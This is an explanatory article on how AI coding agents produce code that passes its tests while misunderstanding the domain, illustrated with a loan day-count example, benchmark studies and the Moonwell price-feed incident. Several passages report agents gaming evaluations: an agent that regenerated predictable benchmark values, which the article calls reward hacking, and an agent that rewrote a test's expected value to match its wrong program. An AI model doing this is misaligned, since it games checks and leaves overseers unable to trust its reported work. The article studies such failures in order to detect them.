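# Detecting AI-written software that passes its tests but misunderstands the problem

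## How software can pass its tests and still misunderstand the problem

A coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs code by itself to carry out a request. People who cannot read everything it writes usually rely on a test suite, a fixed set of example inputs and expected outputs, and accept the program once it passes every test. The program may still be based on a false idea of its subject. For example, it may treat weights in pounds as kilograms, or record a sale on the day of the order when the company's accounts record it on delivery. The part of the world a program deals with is its domain, and its domain model (unrelated to AI models) is whatever would have to be true of that domain for the program's outputs to be right. A domain misunderstanding is a false domain model that shapes the code.

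Suppose a lender makes a loan of 10,000 at 12% simple yearly interest and asks a coding agent for a function that takes a principal and two dates and returns the interest due. The request gives the rate but not the method for counting days. The agent writes a function that treats every month as 30 days and the year as 360. Many financial contracts use this convention, called 30E/360, which counts day 31 of a month as day 30, but this loan agreement counts calendar days over a 365-day year.

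The suite has three tests. Interest over zero days must be 0. Interest from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026 must be 1,200. Doubling the principal must double the interest. The agent's function passes all three, and so would a function that followed the agreement. For 1 January to 1 March 2025 the two disagree:

- Calendar days over 365: 10,000 × 0.12 × 59/365 = 193.97
- 30E/360: 10,000 × 0.12 × 60/360 = 200.00

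The borrower pays 6.03 too much. The function also returns 200.00 for 1 July to 1 September, but those two months have 62 days, so the amount due under the agreement is 203.84 and the borrower pays 3.84 too little.

A loan that starts on 1 January 2025 has 366 possible end dates up to and including 1 January 2026. The two rules give the same result only for the first and last of those dates, which are the two in the test suite. This overlap is not entirely a coincidence, because people like to test cases they can work out in their heads, such as a whole year at 12%, and most ways of counting days give the same result for a whole year. If the author had picked 2024, a leap year, the function would have failed, because it would still have returned 1,200 when the agreement required 1,203.29.

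### Oracles, and what a finite suite can settle

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. It can be an expected value, a rule, a second program or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), define it as a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and what came back, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some inputs. The loan suite has no expected value for 1 March, so it can neither accept nor reject 200.00. The survey compares real oracles with a theoretical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. It calls an oracle sound if everything the oracle accepts is right, and complete if the oracle accepts everything that is right.

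The doubling test shows why both words are needed. It is not sound, even though it works for any pair of dates and so looks stronger than a test with one expected value. It accepts 200.00 on 10,000 together with 400.00 on 20,000, and both are wrong. It is complete only if the tester compares the amounts before rounding. Rounded to whole cents, the right answers are 193.97 and 387.95, so a tester who required the printed amounts to double exactly would reject the correct program and accept the wrong one.

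The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to check its output, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. One example is a program written to find an answer that nobody knows. Checking the output can also be difficult when the arithmetic is easy. Anyone with a calculator can check the interest on a loan for 1 March once they know which rule applies, but the rule depends on the loan agreement and can't be found by calculation.

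The same gap carries over to any further tests the agent writes. If it adds a test for 1 March and works out the expected value by its own rule, that value will be 200.00 and the test will pass. A shared error is a mistake that appears in both a program and the test meant to catch it. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes the simplest form, in which the developer and the language model both miss a case, such as an empty list, and the unit test passes even though the code is broken.

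Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the verdict on a program's output. In 317 of them the verdict came from a formal specification, and in 245 testers derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with "implicit" oracles, which flag obvious faults like crashes and need no knowledge of the domain. These don't help with the loan function, because it never crashes. The remaining 56 were about coping when no automatic oracle is available. Barr and colleagues write that the last source of information is then a human who may know the informal expectations, norms and facts of the domain. For the loan function, this would be someone who has read the loan agreement.

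Using a bigger suite of examples instead would help, though less than one might hope. Any function that multiplies the principal by some factor will pass the three tests, provided the factor is 0 when the dates are the same and 0.12 for the calendar year 2025. For periods between those two lengths, the factor can take any value.

| Rule for counting interest | 1 Jan 2025 to 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan to 1 Mar 2025 | Passes the suite |
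|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days over 365 (the agreement) | 1,200.00 | 193.97 | yes |
| 30E/360 (the agent's function) | 1,200.00 | 200.00 | yes |
| 12% compounded yearly | 1,200.00 | 184.88 | yes |
| Interest for completed years only | 1,200.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| Calendar days over 360 | 1,216.67 | 196.67 | no |

The suite does rule out at least one wrong rule, as the last row shows. Adding a test for 1 March would rule out every wrong rule in the table. Infinitely many others would remain, because for any finite list of dates, someone can write a rule that matches the agreement on those dates and differs from it elsewhere. Most of those rules are silly, and no agent would write them. The dangerous ones are the few in real use somewhere, and a test catches them only if it uses a date on which they differ from the right rule. To choose such a date on purpose, the tester must already suspect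 a problem with how days are counted.

### Three gaps between a passing test and a satisfied user

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces terms for where this kind of failure comes from. It describes software development as a loop in which a developer or an agent keeps revising a program until an evaluator accepts it, and it names the parts of the loop as follows.

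| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the people responsible for the program want it to do. No written version of it is final. | Borrowers pay what their agreements provide |
| R | Requirements: the written, partial approximation to I | "12% simple yearly interest" |
| W | The real world in which the program will run | Signed agreements that count calendar days over 365 |
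| M | Environment model: the conditions the evaluation represents or takes for granted | Whatever the tests take for granted about dates and agreements |
| E | Evaluator: the acceptance procedure | The three tests |
| P | The program | The function that uses 30E/360 |

The loop ends when E(P, R, M) = pass. It changes only P, so it cannot repair a fault in R or M.

The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements (R) and what people want (I). It arises when the requirements omit something or conflict, when people read them differently, or when people's wishes change after the requirements are written. The model gap is the difference between the world as the evaluation represents it (M) and the actual world (W). It arises when the evaluation omits or misstates a real condition. The evaluation gap arises when the evaluation (E) accepts the program (P) although P violates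 R on some execution that M allows, usually because the tests do not cover that execution.

Any of the three can produce a false acceptance, in which E accepts a program that would violate I under at least one relevant condition in W. A false acceptance does not always cause harm. If every loan on the lender's books ran from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026, accepting the function would still be a false acceptance, but nobody would ever notice. Harm can also occur without a false acceptance, for example when a function that was correct when the lender accepted it becomes wrong because the lender moves to agreements with another rule.

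How to classify the loan error depends on what people had written down. The request gave the rate but no day count, so the error starts in the requirement gap, by omission. The function doesn't violate R, and no amount of testing against R alone would expose the error. If the request had said "calendar days over 365", the function would violate R on 1 March and the three tests would have missed it. That would be an evaluation gap, the easiest of the three to repair. If instead the lender's own documentation had wrongly listed 30E/360 as the way its agreements count days, the error would be a model gap. It would be hard to find, because a conscientious tester who added the case of 1 March would look up the rule and expect 200.00. The code is the same in all three cases, so finding out what went wrong requires reading the request, the documentation and the agreement alongside it.

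The requirement gap and the model gap are not always easy to tell apart. The day count is part of what a lender wants while it is still drafting its agreements, but becomes a fact about the world that the software has to respect once borrowers have signed. Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps at once in some of their cases.

A mathematical proof helps only with the evaluation gap. If the proof system is sound, proving that P satisfies R on every execution allowed by M closes that gap completely for the given R and M. But the proof assumes R and M, so it cannot show that they are the right ones. Even if someone proved that the loan function computes 30E/360 correctly for every pair of dates, the borrower would still pay 6.03 too much.

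Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that the two outer gaps are closed. People hold part of their intent tacitly and discover it when something violates it, and reasoning inside M cannot reveal what M leaves out. They allow exceptions where both the intent and the world are strictly bounded. If an 8-bit adder only has to output (x + y) mod 256 under fixed Boolean rules, R can state that exactly and M can list every input. Loan arithmetic is nearly as bounded once somebody has settled the rule, but someone must still check that rule against the borrower's agreement. For most software, the practical aim is to narrow the outer gaps, which Krentsel and colleagues propose to do with a second loop that revises R, M and E as evidence from use comes in.

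### A valid argument from a false premise

The same point is much older than coding agents. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and their version is more useful in one respect, because it shows how domain facts are used. They begin by distinguishing two grammatical moods. According to *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that summarises their definitions, an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and an optative statement describes the environment as we would like the machine to make it. Domain knowledge is indicative, while requirements and specifications are optative. A specification must also be directly implementable, so it can mention only what the machine can sense or control.

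Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, states how the pieces must fit together:

domain facts, specification ⊢ requirement

The sign ⊢ means that the requirement follows logically from the statements to its left, with no further knowledge of the environment. So if the domain facts are true and the machine meets its specification, people get what they asked for.

In Jackson's lift example, the requirement is that the car stop at the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The specification therefore relies on two domain facts. The sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The specification tells the software to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear until the car travels 12 inches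 after the motor goes off, it stops nearly four inches too high, even though the software still meets its specification.

The loan example works the same way. The requirement is that borrowers pay what their agreements provide, and the specification is to return principal × rate × days / 360, with days counted by 30E/360. Meeting the specification would guarantee the requirement if the agreements also counted days by 30E/360, but this domain assumption is false. The code therefore implements the specification correctly but does not guarantee that borrowers pay the right amount. A tester who compares the code with the specification will find no error because the two agree.

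Some domain facts are firmer than others. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates domain properties, which hold by natural law or physical constraint, from domain hypotheses, which people assume and which may fail. A third category, expectations, prescribes how people or devices should behave, though the software cannot make them do so. The day count is a hypothesis, as is much of what business software relies on, and such hypotheses can be true for one customer and false for another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a password system that works in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves. The same system fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. Similarly, the agent's loan function would be correct for a lender whose agreements used 30E/360.

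Overlooking a relevant fact does as much damage as assuming a false one. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car designed to release its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so the handbrake can release when the driver wants to stay parked.

### Misunderstanding, slip, style and gaming

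A program can be wrong without containing a misunderstanding. Suppose the agent had written a function for calendar days over 365, with a table of month lengths, and had swapped the entries for April and May. The table still adds up to 365 and the function passes all three tests, but from 1 April to 1 May it counts 31 days and returns 101.92 instead of the 98.63 due. This is a slip, because the domain model is correct and the error is in carrying it out. A slip contradicts the code's stated purpose, so a careful reader could find this one with a calendar and no knowledge of the loan. In a misunderstanding, the comments, variable names and arithmetic may be consistent with one another and still all be wrong about the loan agreement.

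Some errors are hard to classify. If a function counts both the first and the last day of a loan, the cause may be an off-by-one slip or a mistaken belief about the agreement, and the code alone may not show which.

Clean code should not be taken as evidence of a sound domain model. A function that calculates 193.97 through two hundred lines of tangled loops, with variables called x1 and x2, is unpleasant to maintain, but it handles the loan correctly. The 30E/360 function may well be more elegant, even though it gets the loan wrong.

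Gaming the tests is harder to separate from misunderstanding, because both produce software that passes the tests and defeats what the user wanted. Krentsel and colleagues report that an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps data under names and returns it on request, delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark's values were predictable, and the agent's program regenerated them instead of storing them. The researchers call this reward hacking, and define it as a false acceptance in which the loop selects a program because its unwanted behaviour improves its score. The definition requires neither deception nor intent. They illustrate the boundary with a race, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program interfere because of their timing. A race that the tests miss is an ordinary false acceptance, but it is reward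 hacking if the agent caused the race by removing locks to gain speed.

This suggests that we can roughly tell the two apart by replacing the wrong program with a correct one and checking whether the score drops. For the key-value store it drops sharply, because correct storage is slower. For the loan it doesn't change, because the correct 365-day rule passes the same three tests as 30E/360. The method fails when the suite itself contains the wrong rule. If a test expects 200.00 for 1 March, the correct function fails it, and we would need the agent's working record to see whether it started from 30E/360 or switched to it after a failed test.

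The loan error is closest to what Krentsel and colleagues call hallucination, which they define as working from a requirement that nobody wants or a false assumption about the world. One of their examples is an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. The term also covers calls to software packages that do not exist. Those are a much milder problem because an evaluator that runs the code catches them at once, whereas code with an invented day-count rule runs without error.

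### What "misunderstanding" commits one to

We can judge whether a program misunderstands its problem without a theory of the agent's mind, by asking what would have to be true for the program's outputs to be right. The loan function's outputs would be right only if the agreement counted days by 30E/360, which it doesn't. The code contains that false assumption whether an agent wrote it, a tired programmer wrote it, or somebody copied it from a bond-pricing library. An agent might even describe the 365-day rule correctly in its summary of the work and still submit the 30E/360 function, and the code would contain the same misunderstanding.

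A stronger sense of "understanding" comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of the text corresponds to, give reasons for each piece, and see how to change the program when the world changes.

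Naur based his argument on his own experience with large systems and on what colleagues told him. In one case, a group took over a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, to extend it to a larger language. They had the annotated program text, the full documentation and every reason to use them. Several of their major proposals would still have wrecked the compiler's structure, as its original developers saw immediately. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

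Naur's argument does not prove that an agent which sees only a repository can never understand the program in it, although his claim at full strength would imply this. He reasoned that a theory depends on seeing similarities between situations, that no list of criteria can capture such similarities, just as none can capture the likeness of faces or tunes, and that the theory must therefore stay with people. Software that learns from examples now recognises faces and tunes without any such list. So even if he was right that written rules are not enough, it does not follow that only humans can have what is missing. His cases also do not rule out that a very good reader of documentation would have done better than that second group did.

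His account of what a programmer with the theory can do is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion. Applied to the loan function, it raises the question of what the number 360 corresponds to in the world. An agent can answer fluently and correctly that 30E/360 is a standard convention in finance, but the number has to be justified by a clause in this borrower's agreement, and that clause specifies 365.

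## What test-passing code gets wrong, and how often

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from the history of real software projects. Each task gives an agent a project as it stood before some past change, along with a description of the bug or missing feature. The agent writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, and solves the task if the patch passes tests the agent has not seen. The developers who made the original change wrote many of these tests to check their own solution.

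In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many accepted patches fail stronger tests. They used patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. They added tests for code that the old tests had not exercised, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The 19.78% covers every kind of wrong behaviour, so an off-by-one index counts as much as a misread accounting rule.

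Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. It also cites an audit called PatchDiff, in which the average for three later systems was 7.8%. A more thorough search finds more errors in the same code, so the higher recent figure does not mean that agents have got worse.

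OpenAI examined the tasks instead of the patches. It stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the material in training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, on which the best models' solve rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

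An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

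The faults were of four main kinds: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, prompts that mislead, and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, low coverage was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Part of the difference may be because a reviewer has to think of a wrong program that would pass a weak test in order to notice the weakness. The true share could be higher than either figure, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. These are percentages of tasks, not of incorrect patches, since an agent can still write a correct patch for a task with weak tests.

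### Tests that reject correct programs

A test is too strict if it demands something the task never asked for, such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. Such tests make agents look worse than they are. They also distort studies of wrong code, because a patch that fails a new test may be correct but solve the problem differently. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 39 sources on this question. They report that for 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the tests first added for SWE-ABS were tied to details of the developers' own patch. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

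Some tests reject correct code because they encode a wrong understanding of the problem. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) corrects SciCode, a benchmark of research problems written by scientists. It reports 262 defects in the original, 192 of which made correct solutions fail. Spotting 150 of those 192 required knowledge of physics or mathematics. In 33 cases, the expected answer used a wrong method, sign or symmetry. Another 14 tests could not distinguish correct physics from incorrect physics, including one whose input was the same forwards and backwards.

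### How many of these errors are misunderstandings

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the false beliefs behind incorrect patches. They chose open-weight models because these expose their reasoning as text, and ran four of them on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of the 400 runs, 188 ended in an incorrect patch. An AI model split the reasoning into factual claims, about 191 per run, and an AI agent checked each claim against the task, the code and the documentation. The researchers then traced the defects in the incorrect patches by hand.

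They traced 127 of the 188 patches, about two thirds, to at least one false claim. When they replayed runs and corrected such a claim just before submission, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, which is good evidence that the false beliefs mattered. However, most of these beliefs were not about the domain. Of the agent's claims about the existing code, 13.5% were false, compared with 5.5% of its claims about what the task required. In one example, the agent believed that the code handled every numbered email field when it handled only the first two, a mistake it could have made while understanding email perfectly well. The benchmark rejected all 188 patches, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for wrong patches that pass.

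Other work also suggests that domain errors are a minority of errors in general-purpose software. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that needed only a simple patch but that no agent had solved. The fixes passed the agents' own tests. In 10 tasks, the agent misjudged where or how broadly to make the change, for instance by repairing the display of a wrong value instead of the code that produced it. Only one failure came from missing domain knowledge about how the typesetting language TeX formats mathematics. Twelve unusually difficult tasks are too few to estimate how often domain errors occur.

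*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists a broader range of errors, drawn from 212 changes to open-source projects. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, so only the kinds of error matter here. Some patches fixed a fault in one place and left it in another. Others changed nothing, solved the wrong problem, deleted unrelated code, or used functions and variables that did not exist. A compiler catches nonexistent functions and variables, but several of the other errors passed whenever the project had no test for the change. A misunderstanding of the domain would most likely be classed as "wrong solution", which also covers many errors unrelated to the domain.

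### Scientific software

Domain knowledge matters more when the software does science. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 tasks from 98 projects in 20 scientific fields and tested eight agents on them. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, but a private set determined whether they succeeded. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.64% on the visible tests but passed every private test on only 47.90% of tasks. Given its high visible score, most of its patches for the 62 tasks it failed must have passed all or nearly all of the visible tests.

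Xu and colleagues sorted the failures into four categories. They counted four of Opus 5's failures separately as runtime or evaluation problems, which leaves 58.

| Category | What went wrong | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Range over eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or abstraction | The repair uses wrong or incomplete science | 24 | 18 | 15–31 |
| Surface repair | The repair treats the symptom and leaves the cause | 2 | 13 | 2–15 |
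| Incomplete repair | One part is right, but the rest of the system does not fit it | 21 | 21 | 19–48 |
| Generalisation | The repair handles the case at hand but not others under the same principle | 11 | 19 | 6–28 |

Wrong science accounts for 41% of Opus 5's categorised failures and 25% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If failures to generalise also count as misunderstandings, which seems reasonable, the shares rise to 60% and 52%. The shares also depend on who labelled the failures. Xu and colleagues did this by hand and gave each failure exactly one category, although a repair can easily be both scientifically wrong and incomplete. They do not report in the main text how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. I would treat the table as good evidence that wrong science is a common cause of failure in this kind of software, but I would not rely on the exact split.

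Scientific explanations did not reliably help the agents. Xu and colleagues compared results with and without them on the 91 tasks where they could remove the explanations without changing anything else. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 tasks with the explanations and 15 without, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with and 33 without. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Based on individual cases, the researchers suggest that an explanation can supply a constraint missing from the code but can also lead an agent to settle on an idea too early.

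### When the agent's own tests pass

In practice an agent often writes its own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied this with 17 tasks in finite-element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. The instructions set out the physics and the required calculation in detail. Six models were tested in two set-ups, with five attempts per task in each set-up, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 1,020 attempts, 926 produced a submitted program, and 249 of those programs (27%) failed an independent check against reference results.

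Hamdi and colleagues then looked at why the agents' own checks had not caught the errors. In 73.1% of the 249 cases, the agent had tested too narrow a range of situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general signs of consistency, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also show. 137 cases had both problems.

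In 28.5% of cases, the program and its tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In a task about how materials harden, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both its program and its tests' expected results. All its tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed. In another task, it replaced the correct expected stress in a test with a calculation that matched its incorrect program. The researchers found this kind of accommodation in 12.0% of cases.

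These percentages overlap because a case could receive several labels. Three AI models labelled every case, and a fourth decided the 145 cases on which they did not fully agree. People read more than 20 of the runs to develop the categories but did not label the whole set. More importantly, the labels describe failures of checking, so 28.5% is not the share of misunderstandings. A wrong formula copied into the test by accident would get the same label as a misunderstanding.

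### Simulations of the wrong problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often AI-written code relies on a wrong model of its domain. The study used MOOSE, a simulation platform in which the user writes an input file listing the equation terms, material properties and boundary conditions. Because the file states the problem piece by piece, a checker can compare it with an expert's version without running the simulation.

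Three models each answered 220 requests, with one attempt per request. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the expert's. In a second experiment, where the models first wrote down the problem they intended to solve, the figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra, so newer models do not always do better. Nearly all the errors in the first experiment were in the physics, most often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. In a subset that Song and colleagues solved numerically, 56 of 63 files with an error gave results more than 1% away from the reference, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check.

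These rates are high partly because the conditions were hard. The models could not test or revise their first answers, and the OpenAI models ran with reasoning turned off. The only acceptance test was whether the file ran, a much weaker check than a test suite. The comparison was also literal, so a correct file in another system of units would count as wrong, and a mistyped coefficient would count the same as a misunderstood one.

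### Why the rates cannot be averaged

No study gives a general rate of domain misunderstanding in code written by agents. The available figures are percentages of different things.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Patches that fail stronger tests | Patches that had passed | 19.78% |
| OpenAI | Tasks labelled mainly as low-coverage | All 731 tasks | 9.4% (engineers), 4.1% (agent review) |
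| Wang and colleagues | Patches traced to a false claim | 188 incorrect patches | 68% |
| Xu and colleagues | Failures from wrong science, Claude Opus 5 | 58 categorised failures | 41% |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Programs that share an error with their tests | 249 incorrect programs | 28.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Files that describe the wrong problem | Files that ran | 41–60% |

Multiplying the share of accepted patches that are wrong (about 20%) by the share of failures that come from wrong science (41%) gives about 8%, but this is not a sound estimate of how many accepted patches contain a misunderstanding. The 20% comes from many agents working on general-purpose software, and the 41% comes from one agent working on tasks that people chose because the science mattered. Nothing suggests that the 41% applies to wrong patches in general-purpose software. Wu and colleagues declined to pool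 error rates even for the narrower question of whether patches are correct, because the studies used different samples and different ways of deciding what was wrong.

None of these six studies counts errors in business rules separately. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how they arise. An agent finds a tidy patch that passes the tests, and then an expert recognises that it breaks a policy nobody had written into the project. How often this happens probably varies a great deal between companies, depending on how much of their policy they have written down.

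### Five kinds of domain misunderstanding

Knowing what form these errors take helps more in finding them than knowing how often they occur. Most of the cases in these studies fit one of five kinds.

- Wrong quantity or unit: the program takes a number to measure something it does not. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked agents to reproduce results from physics papers. One agent read the symbol k as the "hopping parameter" common in modern software, but the paper used it for the tension of a string.
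- Wrong rule or convention: the program follows a rule that is correct somewhere else. The 30E/360 loan function is an example, and so is a program that uses the opposite sign convention from the instrument whose data it reads.
- Wrong boundary of validity: the program uses a rule outside the range in which it works. An agent in the study by Qiu and colleagues replaced the full equations for an atomic nucleus with a simpler model. This gave reasonable values for the size and total binding energy of the nucleus, but the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5.
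- Missing domain case: the program leaves out something that happens in the world. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that copied an omission from a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The model had no term for the tritium that escapes as defects in the material heal, so the program overestimated how much stayed trapped.
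- Right principle not extended: the program applies a correct rule to too few cases. One task in SWE-bench Science concerns a correction to medical spectroscopy data that has to work for four sets of signals as well as two.

The last three are easy to confuse. A program with a wrong boundary applies its rule too widely, and one that fails to extend a principle applies its rule too narrowly. When a domain case is missing, the program has no rule for it, so reading the code closely may not help unless the reader already knows the case exists.

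## Writing down what the code assumes about its domain

A false belief about the domain is hard to find until someone writes it down, because everything built on it is consistent. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes coding agents that adopt an unchecked premise and then reason consistently from it. One agent read the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program was unavailable, and concluded that it lacked permission to do the job. Asking such an agent to recheck its reasoning may not help, because the steps after the premise are sound. The premise has to be written down so that someone can check it against what they know or against a document. The later checks also need it written down, because their oracles depend on it.

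The work has five steps:

1. List each quantity in the program with its unit, its source, the range it should fall in and the convention behind it.
2. Have the agent state the assumptions it made.
3. Mark whether each assumption comes from the request, from a document or from nowhere.
4. For each doubtful assumption, find an input on which the rival readings give different answers.
5. Put that input to someone who knows.

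None of the studies below tests all five steps together, but several test one or two of them.

### The Moonwell price feed

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains. Borrowers deposit one crypto token as collateral and borrow others, and if the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral in exchange. The service therefore needs a dollar price for every token. (People in the trade call a price feed an oracle, which is a different thing from a test oracle.)

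One of the tokens, cbETH, represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and working out its dollar price took one multiplication:

1.12 ether per cbETH × about 1,960 dollars per ether ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH

On 15 February a routine change to the price feeds took effect without that multiplication. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the feed used only the exchange rate to ether and so reported a price of about $1.12. Bots repaid about $1 of debt at a time and took a cbETH worth $2,200 in return. They took 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with about $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans no longer backed by collateral. Borrowers' net losses were about $2.68 million, according to a summary of the later recovery proposal on the site of MEXC, a crypto exchange. Monitoring caught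 the wrong price within minutes, but correcting it required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

The commit lists the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but it is unclear how responsible the model was for the error. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, blames the AI but does not include the price configuration in its list of Claude's contributions. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed the model later said that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project's testing instead.

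The team said it had unit and integration tests and an audit. Rekt reports that an AI reviewer and human reviewers had reviewed the change, and that 99.1% of the governance vote was in favour. Claude had also improved one of the checks, but it required the reported price to be greater than zero, so a price of 1.12 passes.

### Filling in the list

For Moonwell, the list needs only three rows.

| Quantity | Unit | Source | Expected range | Convention |
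|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate of cbETH | ether per cbETH | cbETH/ETH feed | a little above 1 | includes rewards earned so far |
| Price of ether | dollars per ether | ETH/USD feed | about 1,960 | market price |
| Price of cbETH for lending | dollars per cbETH | both feeds | about 2,200 | exchange rate × price of ether |

The program used the exchange rate as the lending price, and the unit column shows why that cannot be right. But the column only helps if whoever fills it in looks up the unit. An agent that wrongly assumes the feed reports dollars will write "dollars" beside it, and the list will then contain the same error as the code.

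The expected range should therefore come from an independent source, such as the market price of cbETH that morning. Comparing 1.12 with 2,200 exposes the error even if both the list and the code have the wrong unit. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy, who pointed out that there was "no test case for price sanity". A range can also catch faults that start outside the code. In November 2025, after a hack at another service, one of Moonwell's feeds valued a single token at more than 1.6 million ether, which cost Moonwell about $3.7 million.

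A rule's range is the set of cases it covers. Wang and colleagues examined false claims that agents made about their tasks' requirements and found that two thirds were errors of scope. The agent understood what the requirement demanded but applied it to more or fewer cases than intended. A row that reads "interest accrues daily" is therefore incomplete without the loans and dates to which the rule applies.

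### What the agent can report

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 AI-generated programs and found at least two unstated assumptions in every one, with a mean of 3.8. It has the model list its assumptions along with the code, so that a developer can confirm or change each one. The list has six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance and security. The unit of a price feed might loosely count as data format, but the day-count rule in the loan example fits none of the categories. An agent asked only to state its assumptions could easily write only about error handling, so it is better to ask explicitly for the unit, source, range and convention of each quantity.

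The agent's own account of its decisions also needs to be compared with an independent list. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that extracts the decisions the agent reports. The add-on also has another AI model look for decisions in the request and the changed code, without seeing the agent's report. Over 40 tasks this produced 262 decisions, of which 116 appeared only in the independent review, 89 only in the agent's account, and 57 in both. The add-on matched entries by their wording, so some decisions counted separately may be the same one in different words, but the overlap is small enough that relying on either list alone looks unwise. Without the add-on, the agent stated what the request had left open for only 4.3% of the decisions in its final messages.

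### Where each assumption comes from

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit only if someone can quote the clause of the request that states it. Fang and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the quoted text must support one answer and rule out the other. In the loan request, someone defending the 30E/360 function could quote "12% simple yearly interest", but those words fit a 365-day year equally well, so under the stricter rule the day count has no source in the request.

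Rereading the request for unclear wording will not find such gaps. *HiddenLens* (2026) distinguishes hidden assumptions from ambiguous and vague statements because a hidden assumption is absent from the text. What is missing also depends on the domain, so a reader unfamiliar with day-count conventions will see nothing wrong with the loan request.

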